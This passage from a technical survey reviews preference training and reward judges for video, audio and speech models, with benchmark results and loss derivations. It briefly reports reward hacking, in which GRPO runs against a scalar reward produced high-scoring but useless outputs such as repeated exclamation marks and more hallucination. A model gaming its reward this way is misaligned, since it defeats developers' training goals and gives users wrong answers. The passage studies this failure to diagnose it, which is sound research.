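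Some methods, including the one in *Relevant Evidence Decoding for Audio-Visual Hallucination Mitigation* (2026), work only while the model is answering, without changing its weights. Chen and colleagues tried an older method of this type, designed for pictures, and it raised accuracy on sound questions by only 0.5 points.

### Questions that need both channels

Training on pairs about a single channel can also improve answers to questions about both channels together. AVHBench includes questions about whether a soundtrack matches its video. On these, Qwen2.5-Omni without preference training gave nearly the same answer every time and scored 54.7%, while MoD-DPO++ scored 69.7%. On Daily-Omni, a test of joint understanding, MoD-DPO++ raised accuracy from 47.3% to 53.8%, compared with 51.4% for plain DPO. Adding training pairs about matching and joint captioning brought no further gain on the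 hallucination tests. But those tests mostly cover one channel at a time, so joint pairs may still help with questions such as which of two dogs is barking.

A joint question should also be impossible to answer from the picture or the sound alone. *Boosting Omni-Modal Language Models* (2026) warns that strong visual evidence lets models answer some audio-video questions without the sound, which inflates their scores. For example, if only one dog in the clip opens its mouth, a model can answer "Which dog is barking?" from the picture alone. A developer can find such questions by testing a model on each one with only the picture, then with only the sound.

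A speech recogniser should sometimes use the picture to work out what was said. *Enhancing Audiovisual Speech Recognition through Bifocal Preference Optimization* gives an example in which a recogniser writes "chair to mirror" when the speaker says "cherry tomatoes", even though the tomatoes are on screen. This 2024 method, an early use of preference pairs for video with sound, changes either the input or the transcript. When it changes the input, by masking important words with noise or flipping the video, it trains the model to give the correct transcript a lower probability. To change the transcript, it uses ChatGPT to write plausible wrong versions that swap in similar-sounding words ("vases" for "bases"), contain mistakes typical of casual speech, or change words that the picture could have confirmed.

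| Pairs used | Words wrong, instructional videos | Words wrong, first-person videos |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5% | 59.9% |
| Masked sound | 9.4% | 59.2% |
| Flipped picture | 9.7% | 59.3% |
| Cropped picture | 12.1% | 61.5% |
| Similar-sounding words | 9.5% | 59.8% |
| Words visible in the picture | 9.7% | 59.3% |
| All except cropped pictures, plus casual-speech errors | 9.3% | 59.2% |

Masked sound alone did almost as well as the full mixture. However, if noise covers the word "tomatoes" while tomatoes are on screen, the input term makes the correct transcript less likely, even though a good recogniser should use the picture to fill in the word. Flipping the picture also leaves the tomatoes recognisable, although it does make printed words harder to read. The method would fit its purpose better if it masked the word in the sound and compared the true picture with one that has no tomatoes.

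### Overcorrection

After preference training, a model that used to invent sounds may start to miss real ones or rely too heavily on the other channel. Chen and colleagues' figures imply that OmniDPO reduced the share of absent objects that Qwen2.5-Omni claimed to see from 40% to 10%, but raised the share of visible objects that it denied seeing from 11% to 21%. The share of absent sounds that it claimed to hear fell from 64% to 40%, while the share of real sounds that it missed rose from 1% to 5%. Accuracy improved for both objects and sounds, but an assistant for a blind user might need to miss as little as possible.

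When Baid and colleagues used ACPO's sensitivity pairs without attribution pairs, the model overcorrected, and its accuracy on picture questions fell below that of the untrained model. The likely reason is that the input term also penalises the parts of the caption that are still true, here the brown dog and the grass. Yang and colleagues gave the same explanation for masked photographs. Scoring only the word "barking" might avoid this, and Deng and colleagues took a similar approach with edited photographs. With the full mixture, accuracy on picture questions was 77.7%, compared with 77.2% for the untrained model. Accuracy still fell from 85.0% to 83.5% on CMM questions where sound may mislead the model about the picture. Baid and colleagues suggest that the original model did well on these partly because it ignored the sound.

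In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) gave models two passages, one as text and one as an image. Each passage supported a different false answer to a question that the models could already answer correctly. Scores ranged from −100, if the model always followed the text, to 100, if it always followed the image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B mostly followed whichever came last, scoring −68.9 with the image first and 68.5 with the text first.

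They then trained it with DPO on 1,834 pairs. In each, the chosen response was the true answer and the rejected one was the false answer in a misleading image. The model followed images less often after training, with the rate falling from 41.1% to 38.2%. With the text first, its score moved slightly towards balance, to 65.6. With the image first, it moved further towards the text, to −88.1. Every pair penalised following the image and none penalised following the text, so the data didn't train the model to treat the two evenly. Supervised fine-tuning moved both scores closer to zero, but it used a further 786 examples and a higher learning rate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of DPO.

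For video with sound, this is a reason to avoid a set of pairs in which the picture is always the misleading channel. A model trained only on muted dogs and swapped soundtracks could learn to discount the picture instead of using the sound. But the experiment gives little evidence of how large that effect would be. It used one model, its images were pictures of text, and it included no sound. Both sources were also wrong, whereas a question about a video usually makes clear which channel to trust. The order effect may not carry over either, since models such as Qwen2.5-Omni always put each chunk's picture tokens before its sound tokens. The safer design makes each channel misleading equally often and includes ordinary clips in which the dog is both visible and audible.

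## Judging responses about images and video

Responses sampled from a model have to be ranked, unlike pairs in which a developer made the rejected response by damaging a correct one. For example, if a clip shows a cyclist who holds out his left arm and then turns right, a model asked to describe it might answer "A cyclist signals left but turns right" on one attempt and "A cyclist signals and turns left" on another. A program could check responses to a question with a short known answer, but a description has no single correct wording, so a person or another model has to judge which response is better.

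The extra work can be worthwhile, because sampled responses, unlike many planted errors, contain mistakes that the model really makes.

### People, captions and frames

| Judge | What it receives | What it tends to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | The whole clip, with replay | Brief details, especially when hurried | Viewing time |
| A text model | A detailed caption of the clip | Anything the caption leaves out or gets wrong | One caption per video |
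| A multimodal model | A sample of the frames | Events between frames, and details it can't recognise | Processing the frames for each judgment |

In Sun and colleagues' work, each human comparison of responses about a single picture cost about 30 cents. Judging responses about video takes longer. If three people each watch a five-minute video for each of 10,000 pairs of responses, the viewing alone takes 2,500 hours.

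People also disagree. To build a test of reward models, *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) had three doctoral students write criteria for comparing responses and then label the pairs. It discarded 23% of the examples because the criteria were invalid, and then 15% because the labels conflicted. *You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used about 94,000 judgments by 1,116 crowdworkers, who compared 19 models' answers to 497 questions about videos. Some of the judgments formed loops, in which people preferred answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. To get a consistent ranking, it had to drop 22% of the links between answers. Loops can come from careless viewing, but also from answers that are about equally good.

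In 2024, the LLaVA-Hound project used a text-only model to judge responses about video. GPT-4V wrote a detailed caption of each video, and the text-only model scored the candidate responses against that caption. This saves work because one caption serves for every response about the same video. But if the caption is only "a cyclist signals at a junction and turns", the judge can't check which description of the turn is right. It may also treat a true detail as a hallucination because the detail isn't in the caption, and training on such verdicts teaches the model to leave details out. In the TEMPLE project's check, the model's captions left out most of the events. Newer models write better captions, but a text-only judge still has no information about the video beyond its caption.

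A multimodal judge doesn't rely on a caption, but it does depend on the frames it receives. If the only frame near the junction shows the cyclist's outstretched left arm, the wrong description looks correct. *VideoRewardBench* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested LLaVA-Critic-72B, an open model trained to judge responses, with different numbers of frames. The model picked the better response 52.0% of the time with one frame and 63.0% with 64, compared with 50% for guessing.

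### How accurate the judges are

VideoRewardBench has 1,563 pairs about videos of up to ten minutes, most of them under a minute. Zhang and colleagues made the pairs differently for each type of question:

- For long descriptions, several models wrote responses and three people voted on each pair. Where one question had several pairs, the researchers dropped the one that was easiest to tell apart.
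- For short answers, the chosen response is the known answer and the rejected one is a wrong option. Nobody judged these pairs.
- For knowledge and reasoning, one model answered each question ten times, and the researchers paired a right answer with a wrong one. Three people then checked the reasoning behind the right answer.
- For safety, the pair contrasts a harmful response with a safe one of similar length, and three people confirmed the labels.

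The table gives accuracy in percent for the 28 judges they tested.

| Type of question | Pairs | Median judge | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long descriptions | 283 | 64.0 | 74.6 (GPT-4o mini) |
| Short answers | 413 | 44.0 | 55.9 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Knowledge | 238 | 54.4 | 65.5 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Reasoning | 278 | 52.2 | 67.3 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Safety | 351 | 62.0 | 88.0 (LLaVA-Critic-72B) |
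| All | 1,563 | 54.8 | 63.6 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

The median for short answers is below 50%, so the typical judge preferred the wrong answer more often than the right one. The selection of questions probably explains this. For short answers, knowledge and reasoning, Zhang and colleagues kept only questions that Qwen2-VL-7B had answered incorrectly, and other models are likely to choose the same wrong options. The low scores therefore exaggerate how often a judge would be wrong on ordinary questions. They are more relevant to a developer who collects pairs from a model's mistakes, because a similar model acting as judge may make the same mistakes.

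These judges date from 2025 or earlier. Yang and colleagues tested some newer ones on the same pairs, and GPT-5 averaged 68.2% across the five types, compared with 64.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the original study. But scores from the two studies are hard to compare. R1-Reward, an open judge, averaged 38.4% in the first study and 61.2% in the second, while LLaVA-Critic-7B fell from 56.9% to 14.7%, with only 1.4% on the safety pairs. Random guessing would score far higher, so the scoring program probably couldn't parse many of LLaVA-Critic-7B's verdicts.

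*Longer responses.* Responses in VideoRewardBench average about 100 words, but many current models reason at length before answering. To address this, *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Video Understanding Reward Bench (VURB), whose responses average over 1,100 tokens. Five models answered questions with known answers about 440 videos, some of them an hour long. A small language model checked the final answers, and the researchers paired right responses with wrong ones whose length differed by at most 25%. Three people then read the responses, and any one of them could remove a pair if the reasoning didn't support the answer, which left 2,100 of the 2,450 pairs.

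| Judge | General videos | Reasoning | Long videos | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoDRM (trained by Wei and colleagues) | 65.6 | 62.8 | 62.2 | 63.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.6 | 63.1 | 63.0 | 62.9 |
| Seed1.6-VL-Thinking | 61.6 | 60.3 | 69.0 | 62.6 |
| VideoGRM (trained by Wei and colleagues) | 54.7 | 62.0 | 61.8 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 51.3 | 51.0 | 57.1 | 52.4 |

The median score of all 18 judges is 54.4%. GPT-5.2 received at most 16 frames per video, so its score may understate what it can do.

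The scoring rule makes judges that compare two responses look worse than they are. Each judge voted eight times on every pair, with the responses in random order, and had to pick the right one at least five times, so a tie counted as an error. A judge that tossed a coin would score about 36%, not 50%. VideoDRM scores each response separately and almost never ties, so guessing would score 50% for that kind of judge. The rule also affects how much voting seems to help. GPT-5.2's score rose from 52.8% with two votes to 62.9% with eight, but a coin-tossing judge's score would also rise, from 25% to 36%.

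The order of the responses also affects the verdict. GPT-5.2 picked the response in one position about 60% of the time, although the better response was equally likely to be in either. A developer can catch many of these errors by asking for a verdict in both orders and discarding the pairs where the verdict changes.

Jin and colleagues' benchmark covers nine tasks and includes 443 pairs of responses about videos. The videos average about three and a half minutes, and the responses come from four models. Each judgment follows a written criterion, so the same two responses can be ranked in opposite ways depending on what the user cares about. This makes it one of the few tests of preferences other than accuracy. Across all nine tasks, which include image and sound generation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.5% with ties allowed, and Jin and colleagues' reward model scored 65.4%. The reward model's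 training data contained pairs about generated video but none about answering questions on a video, so any skill at that task had to carry over from the other data.

VideoRewardBench, VURB and Omni-Reward don't report accuracy on questions about several still images. Their video results are a poor substitute, because a judge of responses about several images has to check which image a detail came from. A small test is easy to make from captioned photographs. The question asks about Image 2, the right response describes Image 2, and the wrong one describes Image 3. If the judge's accuracy drops when the photographs change places, it has the position bias that Xian and colleagues found in models answering questions about several images.

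### Scoring responses one at a time or together

Reward models have three main designs.

To build a *scalar* reward model, the developer replaces the part of a multimodal model that predicts the next word with a small layer that outputs one number. The model reads the video, the question and one response, and the number is the response's score. Training uses the Bradley–Terry loss, −log σ(*r_w* − *r_l*), where *r_w* and *r_l* are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses.

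A *generative* judge reads two responses, writes a comparison and gives a verdict. People can read its reasons, but it takes time to write them, and its verdict can depend on the order of the responses.

*Many-response.* The model reads all the responses in one sequence and gives each one a score.

Wei and colleagues trained a scalar model, VideoDRM, and a generative one, VideoGRM, from the same Qwen3-VL-8B model. They used 35,000 video pairs, which they generated without human labels from questions with known answers, and 210,000 existing image pairs. VideoDRM scored 4.5 points higher than VideoGRM on VURB, though the rule on ties accounts for some of that gap. The two scored about the same on VideoRewardBench, at 64.7% and 64.6%. Training on the video pairs alone raised the scalar model's VURB score from 52.4% to 62.5% but lowered its score on long videos from 57.1% to 51.7%. Adding the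 image pairs raised the long-video score to 62.2%. Two of the five models that generated VURB's responses also generated the training pairs, so both reward models were trained on responses similar in style to some of those in VURB.

Scoring one response at a time wastes computation when the video makes up most of the input. Suppose a video takes 12,000 tokens and each of four responses takes 100. A scalar model that reprocesses the video for each response processes 48,400 tokens, while a many-response model processes 12,400, or about a quarter as many. A generative judge that compares every pair of responses needs six comparisons for four responses and 120 for sixteen. The extra computation matters most in GRPO, which scores a group of responses for every question.

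Yang and colleagues built a many-response model from Molmo2-4B, an open model with four billion parameters. They put a separator token between the responses and used the model's internal vector at the last token of each response to compute its score. With *N* responses, the loss is

$$
\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{r_{\text{best}}}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{r_i}}
$$

For two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry loss. Each response's score can depend on the responses before it but not on those after it, so Yang and colleagues shuffled the order of the responses during training.

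With four responses, joint scoring was 3.9 times as fast as a scalar model on video and about twice as fast on images, where the text is a larger share of the input. The scalar model reprocessed the video for each response, but it could process the video once and reuse the results, as in DPO training on long videos. It would then probably be nearly as fast, so the ability to compare responses is the stronger reason for joint scoring.

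Yang and colleagues tested that benefit by training both designs on the same 73,000 examples. In the video ranking test, which was built from the crowd judgments described earlier, a model picks the best of four answers, so guessing would score 25%.

| Model and scoring | VideoRewardBench | Best of four, video |
|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-4B, one at a time | 60.8% | 37.6% |
| Molmo2-4B, together | 64.3% | 47.1% |
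| Qwen3-VL-4B, one at a time | 58.1% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, together | 64.9% | 47.5% |

Both models did better on video with joint scoring, but Qwen3-VL-4B did better with separate scoring on three image benchmarks that use pairs. With the full 436,000 examples, the Molmo2 version reached 66.3% and 50.7%. Qwen3-VL-4B had scored 64.9% and 47.9% as an ordinary generative judge before any reward training, so its training reduced the compute needed for judging but did not improve accuracy on video.

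The same Molmo2 reward model picked the best of four answers only 50.7% of the time but ordered 77.4% of pairs correctly. Many of those pairs contrast a strong model's answer with a weak model's. A judge's accuracy therefore depends heavily on how close the responses are in quality, and its accuracy on easy pairs is a poor guide to how well it can compare two attempts by the same model.

### Training with the four-billion-parameter judge

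Yang and colleagues then used their reward model to train Molmo2-4B with GRPO on 50,000 open-ended questions, with four responses to each. The trained model improved most on open-ended questions about images. Its win rate on WildVision, where GPT-4 compares responses to questions from real users, rose from 54.6% to 60.2%. Training with a scalar reward model instead raised it only to 55.8%. The reward model's training data included human votes from the WildVision project, which may have helped on this test.

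The gains were much smaller on video. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points on EgoSchema and 1.0 on LongVideoBench, and other video scores stayed about the same. The EgoSchema test had 500 questions, so 1.8 points is nine more correct answers. The reward improved the model's answers to open questions about pictures, but there is little sign that it improved video understanding.

Training against the scalar reward was less stable. In two of the four runs, the model learned to give responses that scored well but were useless or wrong (reward hacking). One run ended with a model that answered everything with repeated exclamation marks, and in another the hallucination rate rose from 39.6% to 52.1%. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference in stability to joint scoring. But both failed runs also had a weaker penalty for drifting from the original model (0.02, compared with 0.05 for the many-response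 run), and none of the four used the many-response run's settings, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the stability came from the judge.

### What a wrong label does to training

Suppose a judge labels pairs correctly with probability *p* and its errors are random. Let Δ be the DPO margin in favour of the response that is really better. A correct label gives a loss of −log σ(Δ) and a wrong one gives −log σ(−Δ), so the average loss is

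$$
\mathcal{L}(\Delta) = -p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-\Delta)
$$

Its derivative is σ(Δ) − *p*, which is zero when

$$
\Delta = \ln \frac{p}{1-p}
$$

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula for a reward model trained on captions that are sometimes wrong. The table shows what the formula implies for DPO with β = 0.1.

| Judge's accuracy | Best margin | Gap between the log-ratios | Lowest average loss |
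|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 65% | 0.62 | 6.2 | 0.65 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 13.9 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 22.0 | 0.33 |

If its errors are random, a judge that is right more than half the time still moves the model in the right direction, though less far than a judge that makes no errors. At 65% accuracy, roughly the level of the best judges on the video benchmarks, the loss can fall only from 0.69 to 0.65, so a loss that settles there doesn't necessarily mean that training has failed.

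The formula describes an average over many similar pairs. A model trained repeatedly on a small set can memorise individual labels, including the wrong ones, and the margins on the mislabelled pairs then keep growing in the wrong direction.

Voting reduces random error. Three independent judges with 65% accuracy give a correct majority about 72% of the time. Repeated votes by a single model aren't independent, but they can still help. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy rose by 10.6 points when it voted nine times instead of once, with the order of the responses reversed in about half the votes.

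Systematic error is worse because neither voting nor more data removes it. Suppose a judge is right about every clip except those in which a cyclist signals one way and turns the other, where it always prefers the description that matches the signal. If these clips make up 35% of the data, the judge's overall accuracy is 65%, as before. But *p* is zero on those clips, so the formula has no finite solution, and training on more of them keeps pushing the model towards the wrong description and makes it more confident.

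Li and colleagues trained a small reward model to prefer human-written captions to model-written captions of the same pictures. It learned to recognise human authorship. On Multimodal RewardBench, where models wrote both responses, it was right only 36% of the time, and the captions it selected mentioned objects that weren't in the picture more often than captions picked at random. Another of their reward models scored 99.8% on the benchmark's safety and bias questions, while a larger one trained the same way scored 18.7%. They traced the difference to length. The smaller of these two models favoured short responses and the larger favoured long ones, so the 99.8% score reflected a length bias rather than excellent judgment.

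Checking for such shortcuts means breaking down the judge's accuracy by length, position and kind of question. A much higher error rate in one group is a warning sign, even if overall accuracy is good.

### Benchmark scores and usefulness

Developers usually choose a judge by its benchmark score. Li and colleagues tested whether that works for reranking, in which a model produces several responses and the judge picks one. Their study used images, not video, and unusually small reward models. Each reward model was a single layer of weights that took the internal vectors of a frozen Qwen3-VL model as input. It learned, without human preference labels, to prefer a caption from the web to a copy with, for example, one colour or number changed.

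Benchmark accuracy didn't predict which reward model picked better responses. On 500 hard questions about photographs, each with 16 sampled answers from an 8B model, the reward model built on Qwen3-VL-2B picked a correct answer 77.6% of the time. The one built on Qwen3-VL-8B did so 74.0% of the time, although it had the higher benchmark score. Choosing the answer to which an untrained 2B model gave the highest likelihood yielded a correct answer 76.0% of the time, although that method scored only 56.9% on VL-RewardBench, which tests judges on single images.

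How well reranking worked depended more on the answers available. When the model was usually right, taking its most common answer beat the reward model by 1.4 to 3.8 points on two tests of mathematics and college-level knowledge. A separate judge did better on the hard questions, where the model was often confidently wrong.

The most useful training data came from the model's own mistakes. Li and colleagues checked sampled responses automatically, paired right ones with wrong ones, and trained a new reward model on 3,462 such pairs. Using it to pick captions lowered the share with an invented object by 5.1 percentage points compared with the model's ordinary output. The new reward model scored 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, down from 67.9% for the one it replaced. The same automatic check supplied many of the training labels and the test result, so the improvement in captions may not extend to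 errors the check can't detect.

Label quality made little difference to DPO itself when Li and colleagues trained a 2B model on pairs of its own responses. The share of captions with an invented object fell from 44.6% to 41.4% with automatically checked labels and to 41.2% with random ones. The share of all mentioned objects that were invented fell from 8.3% to 7.3% with checked labels, but only to 8.2% with random ones. The training changed the model only slightly, so a longer run might show a clearer difference between good and bad labels.

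Other results are more favourable to benchmarks. Li and colleagues cite an earlier finding that, for generative judges, accuracy on VL-RewardBench correlated strongly with success at reranking answers to a multimodal exam. In Wei and colleagues' video experiments, VideoDRM and VideoGRM ranked in the same order on VURB as they did when used to choose between answers. Given eight answers to each question in the video reasoning test Video-Holmes, VideoDRM picked a correct one 63.5% of the time and VideoGRM 54.8%, compared with 44.7% without reranking. These figures leave out questions on which all eight answers were right or all were wrong. However, some of the training pairs came from Video-Holmes's own training set, and on Video-MME the advantage over taking the most common answer was modest. Two reward models are too few to establish a correlation.

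A benchmark can rule out a judge that can't follow a video at all. To choose among the rest, a developer should test them on the responses they will have to judge, by sampling several answers from the model being trained, having people label a few hundred pairs, and measuring how often each judge agrees with the labels. With 500 pairs, the margin of error is about four percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a judge with 65% agreement from one with 75%, but not from one with 67%.

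## Judging responses that depend on hearing

When a user says "Great, another meeting" sarcastically, a judge has to hear the tone to know that "Sounds like you've had enough of them" is a better reply than a cheerful one. If the assistant records that reply twice, once in a clear voice and once in a robotic one, a judge has to compare how the recordings sound to choose between them, and the user's tone may not matter.

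A judge can do one of these jobs well and the other badly. Most of the published evidence is about how speech sounds, so a developer who needs labels for pairs of responses about tone can't rely on it.

### Whether a reply suits the speaker's voice

*Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* tested eleven judges on 189 ambiguous sentences. Each sentence had two recordings in contrasting emotions, and each recording had a reply that suited it. Actors' recordings often left the emotion unclear, so the main test used synthetic speech.

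In the main test, the judge hears one recording and chooses between the replies, as it would when labelling preference pairs. A judge that ignores the voice picks the same reply for both recordings and scores 50%. In an easier test, the judge hears both recordings and matches each to its reply. The table gives accuracy in percent, with and without an instruction to consider emotion and tone.

| Judge | One recording | One recording, with instruction | Both recordings | Both recordings, with instruction |
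|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 55.2 | 65.3 | 84.3 | 91.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 52.1 | 60.1 | 80.6 | 86.0 |
| GPT-4o | 54.2 | 53.8 | 57.1 | 55.9 |
| Voxtral-Small-24B | 52.9 | 53.2 | 53.9 | 54.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 50.0 | 47.1 | 51.7 | 54.1 |

Gemini-3-Pro can clearly distinguish the recordings when given both, but it often fails to use the tone of voice when given only one. A score of 65.3% means that the share of sentences with both choices right exceeded the share with both wrong by about 31 percentage points. If it never got both wrong, it matched its choice to the tone for only about 31% of the sentences and chose the same reply regardless of tone for the rest.

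The researchers also tested the steps separately, first asking each judge to name the emotion, then giving it the correct emotion in writing and asking it to choose a reply. When Gemini-3-Pro passed both tests, it still chose the wrong reply from the audio 26% of the time. These failures made up 19% of all questions, so it must have passed both tests on about 73%. Asking for the emotion first and then the reply might therefore work better than asking for a verdict directly. This would help GPT-4o less, because it more often failed to recognise the emotion.

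Conversations were harder than single sentences. In another 1,000 questions, the user became frustrated at one of two points in a dialogue. The transcript was the same in both versions, and the right reply addressed whatever had gone wrong at that point. No judge scored above 54.5% with one recording, though five people who tried a sample scored between 88% and 92%. On the single sentences, people's scores ranged from 62% to 100%, so some of those questions may be unclear even to careful listeners.

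Synthetic speech doesn't seem to explain the failures. When the researchers repeated the single-sentence test with the actors' recordings, each model's pattern of errors barely changed. Newer judges may do better.

### How a spoken reply sounds

In *Audio Judge*, Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied how to prompt a general audio model to compare two clips. In three of their six tasks, the model had to judge whether a word was pronounced the same way in both clips, whether both had the same speaker, or in which one the same person spoke faster. In the other three, it had to choose the better clip from pairs of English, Mandarin or Thai speech. They tried sending the clips separately and joining them into one recording, with and without worked examples. The table gives GPT-4o-Audio's accuracy in percent, where guessing would score 50%.

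| Prompt | Pronunciation | Speaking rate | English naturalness | Average of six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate clips, no examples | 46.0 | 46.9 | 70.5 | 60.2 |
| Separate clips, four examples | 46.5 | 53.6 | 68.6 | 60.2 |
| Joined clips, no examples | 66.0 | 54.2 | 72.5 | 65.4 |
| Joined clips, four joined examples | 66.5 | 55.3 | 71.0 | 66.9 |
| Two human listeners | 69.5 | 77.8 | 71.0 | 76.2 |

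Joining the clips produced most of the improvement, and examples helped only when they were joined too. Even with the prompt that had the best average, the model was barely better than chance at picking the clip with faster speech. MOSANET+, a specialised model trained on human ratings, scored 85.0% on the English set, well above the prompted judge, but did slightly worse on Thai.

The same project reports much better agreement with people on which *systems* are best. Its SpeakBench test has 82 spoken instructions, such as requests for a particular accent or emotion, and 508 human judgments of replies from 13 systems. Gemini-2.5-Flash judged the replies using three prompts, on content, expression and sound quality, and the majority vote decided the result. Its ranking of the systems had a Spearman correlation of 0.91 with the human ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.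 With a single prompt, the correlation was 0.85.

Rankings can correlate highly even if many individual verdicts are wrong. Suppose system A gives the better reply 70% of the time, and a judge picks the better reply in 60% of pairs, with random errors. The judge then prefers A in 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% of comparisons. Over 1,000 comparisons, A comes out ahead more than 99% of the time. But a developer who used the same verdicts as preference labels would have 40% of the labels wrong.

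Some systematic errors can also leave a ranking unchanged. When people rated two replies as equally good, every model that Manakul and colleagues tested chose the longer one more often. The bias did little damage to the ranking, partly because it helped all the systems by similar amounts. In preference training, the same bias would reward longer answers.

SpeakBench also doesn't show whether a judge can hear what a user's tone implies, because its instructions ask for the required style directly.

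### Loudness, extra words and lively delivery

*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges of speech quality by changing one property of the speech at a time. Four were specialised models built on Qwen2.5-Omni (UniSRM, SQ-LLM and two versions of SpeechJudge), and two were general models, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3.1-Pro. One version of SpeechJudge could only score single clips, so only the other five compared pairs of clips. They judged every pair in both orders, and a tie counted as half a win.

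For loudness, the researchers took 80 synthetic sentences and raised the volume by 6 decibels, which doubles the height of the sound wave. For length, they used 149 pairs of sentences with nearly the same meaning, one simpler and one wordier. For liveliness, they used recordings of ten speakers, each saying 20 sentences in neutral, happy, sad and angry voices. Fifteen people also compared a sample of 60 pairs.

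| Comparison | Judges' average preference for the first clip | Listeners' preference |
|---|---|---|
| Louder or original | 57.8% | 61.2% |
| Wordier or simpler | 70.7% | 54.7% |
| Happy or neutral | 53.1% | 40.7% |
| Sad or neutral | 40.3% | 21.7% |

People liked the louder clips too. But turning up the volume doesn't make a voice more natural, and a model trained with such a judge could get better verdicts just by speaking louder. The judges also preferred wordier sentences, much more strongly than people did. Adding silence to the simpler clip or repeating its words didn't make it win, so duration didn't explain this preference. Telling Gemini-3.1-Pro to ignore length lowered its preference for the wordier clip only from 70.1% to 69.5%.

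Model judges slightly preferred happy speech to neutral speech, while people tended to prefer neutral. Both disliked sad speech, but they heard the clips outside any conversation. A subdued voice may be right for a reply to someone whose dog has just died, yet a judge of general speech quality could rate it worse. Developers therefore shouldn't use such a judge's ratings to teach an assistant which tone to use.

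Scoring one clip at a time doesn't solve these problems. SQ-LLM gave the louder and original clips identical scores on average but chose the louder one 59.1% of the time in direct comparisons. Adding a second of silence at each end barely changed UniSRM's scores, yet the model chose the padded clip only 6.9% of the time. A five-point scale can be too coarse to reveal a bias that decides the choice between two similarly good clips.

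The judges' written reasons didn't reveal the biases either. UniSRM's reasons for its verdicts on the loudness pairs never included words such as "loud" or "volume", and under 1% included technical terms such as "amplitude" or "dB". All of them used general terms such as "naturalness" or "prosody". For the sentence-length pairs, at most 3% of the reasons from three judges mentioned length. Repeated speech came up more often, in 6% to 28% of the judges' reasons. Huo and colleagues counted words, so a judge may have used a cue without naming it. Even so, a developer can't find these biases by reading the explanations.

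### Copying from the prompt and favouring a position

A judge may also base its verdict on the prompt. *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation* (Park, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six models and three common ways of using a judge.

The first approach replaces the recording with a written description of its pitch, volume and other features, often with an emotion label from a separate classifier. The researchers tested six judges on 240 acted recordings covering eight emotions. Given only the descriptions, no judge scored above 19%, and guessing would score 12.5%. When the researchers added the classifier's label, five of the six scored 80%, exactly the classifier's accuracy. A developer who saw only the 80% might conclude that the judges could reason about acoustic features, when they were just copying the label.

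The researchers then supplied a wrong label with the audio. In a separate test, they put a wrong reference label in one of four places in the prompt. In a third, they swapped the order of two joined clips. The table gives results in percent.

| Judge | Emotion accuracy, audio only | Accuracy with description, wrong label and audio | Wrong reference label followed, worst position | Same position chosen after swap, naturalness |
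|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 47 | 10 | 85 | 42 |
| GPT-Audio | 29 | 0 | 99 | 76 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 35 | 0 | 97 | 55 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 13 | 5 | 57 | 100 |
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 68 | 38 | 41 | 87 |
| Voxtral-Small-24B | 17 | 0 | 25 | 87 |

Audio-Flamingo-3 was the best at recognising emotion and the least likely to copy the classifier's wrong label. Identifying which of four languages someone was speaking was easy for most judges, and on that task four of the six almost always ignored the wrong label. Judges therefore seem to copy the label mainly when they can't work out the answer from the sound, which is when a developer might most want to give them a hint.

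The wording around a label also matters. GPT-Audio followed a wrong emotion label 45% of the time when it came after the question and 99% of the time when it was a hint in the scoring instructions. Voxtral-Small-24B followed wrong reference labels less often, but it was right only 32% of the time even when the label was correct, so following them less often isn't evidence of careful listening.

When a judge picks the same position in both orders, it has chosen a different clip each time, and exactly one of the two verdicts is right. If this happens on a fraction *ℓ* of pairs, and *g* is the accuracy over both orders, the accuracy on the remaining pairs is

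$$
a = \frac{g - \ell/2}{1-\ell}
$$

When judging naturalness, Gemini-3-Flash was 69% accurate overall and chose the same position in both orders on 42% of pairs. Discarding those pairs would raise its accuracy to about 83% but remove almost half the data. A consistent verdict can still be wrong. Qwen3-Omni-Instruct was 26% accurate on pairs that compared a clean clip with a noisy one, and it chose the same position in both orders on 38% of them. On the rest, it picked the noisy clip about 89% of the time.

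Joining clips helped GPT-4o-Audio in the earlier study but doesn't suit every judge. Qwen3-Omni-Thinking always chose the same position when the clips were joined. Sending them separately reduced GPT-Audio's position bias on clean and noisy clips but didn't make it more accurate. Separate clips also made Gemini-3-Flash worse at recognising speakers. It chose the same position on all the speaker comparisons, up from 17% with joined clips. Park and colleagues conclude that developers have to test a model together with the way they use it.

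### Training a judge from about 300 human comparisons

The team that tested loudness and length also tried to build a better judge. In *SpeechCritic*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B model to compare two Japanese recordings of the same sentence with an English original, as someone choosing a dubbed voice might. The judge picks an overall winner, rates the recordings separately on speaker similarity, emotion, timing, pronunciation and audio defects, and gives reasons.

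Japanese listeners labelled 315 comparisons for development and 290 for testing. The researchers used the development set to find automatic measurements that predicted the listeners' verdicts, such as the difference between each candidate's duration and the original's. For each measurement that helped, they fitted a formula that turns the gap Δ between the candidates into probabilities for A, a tie and B:

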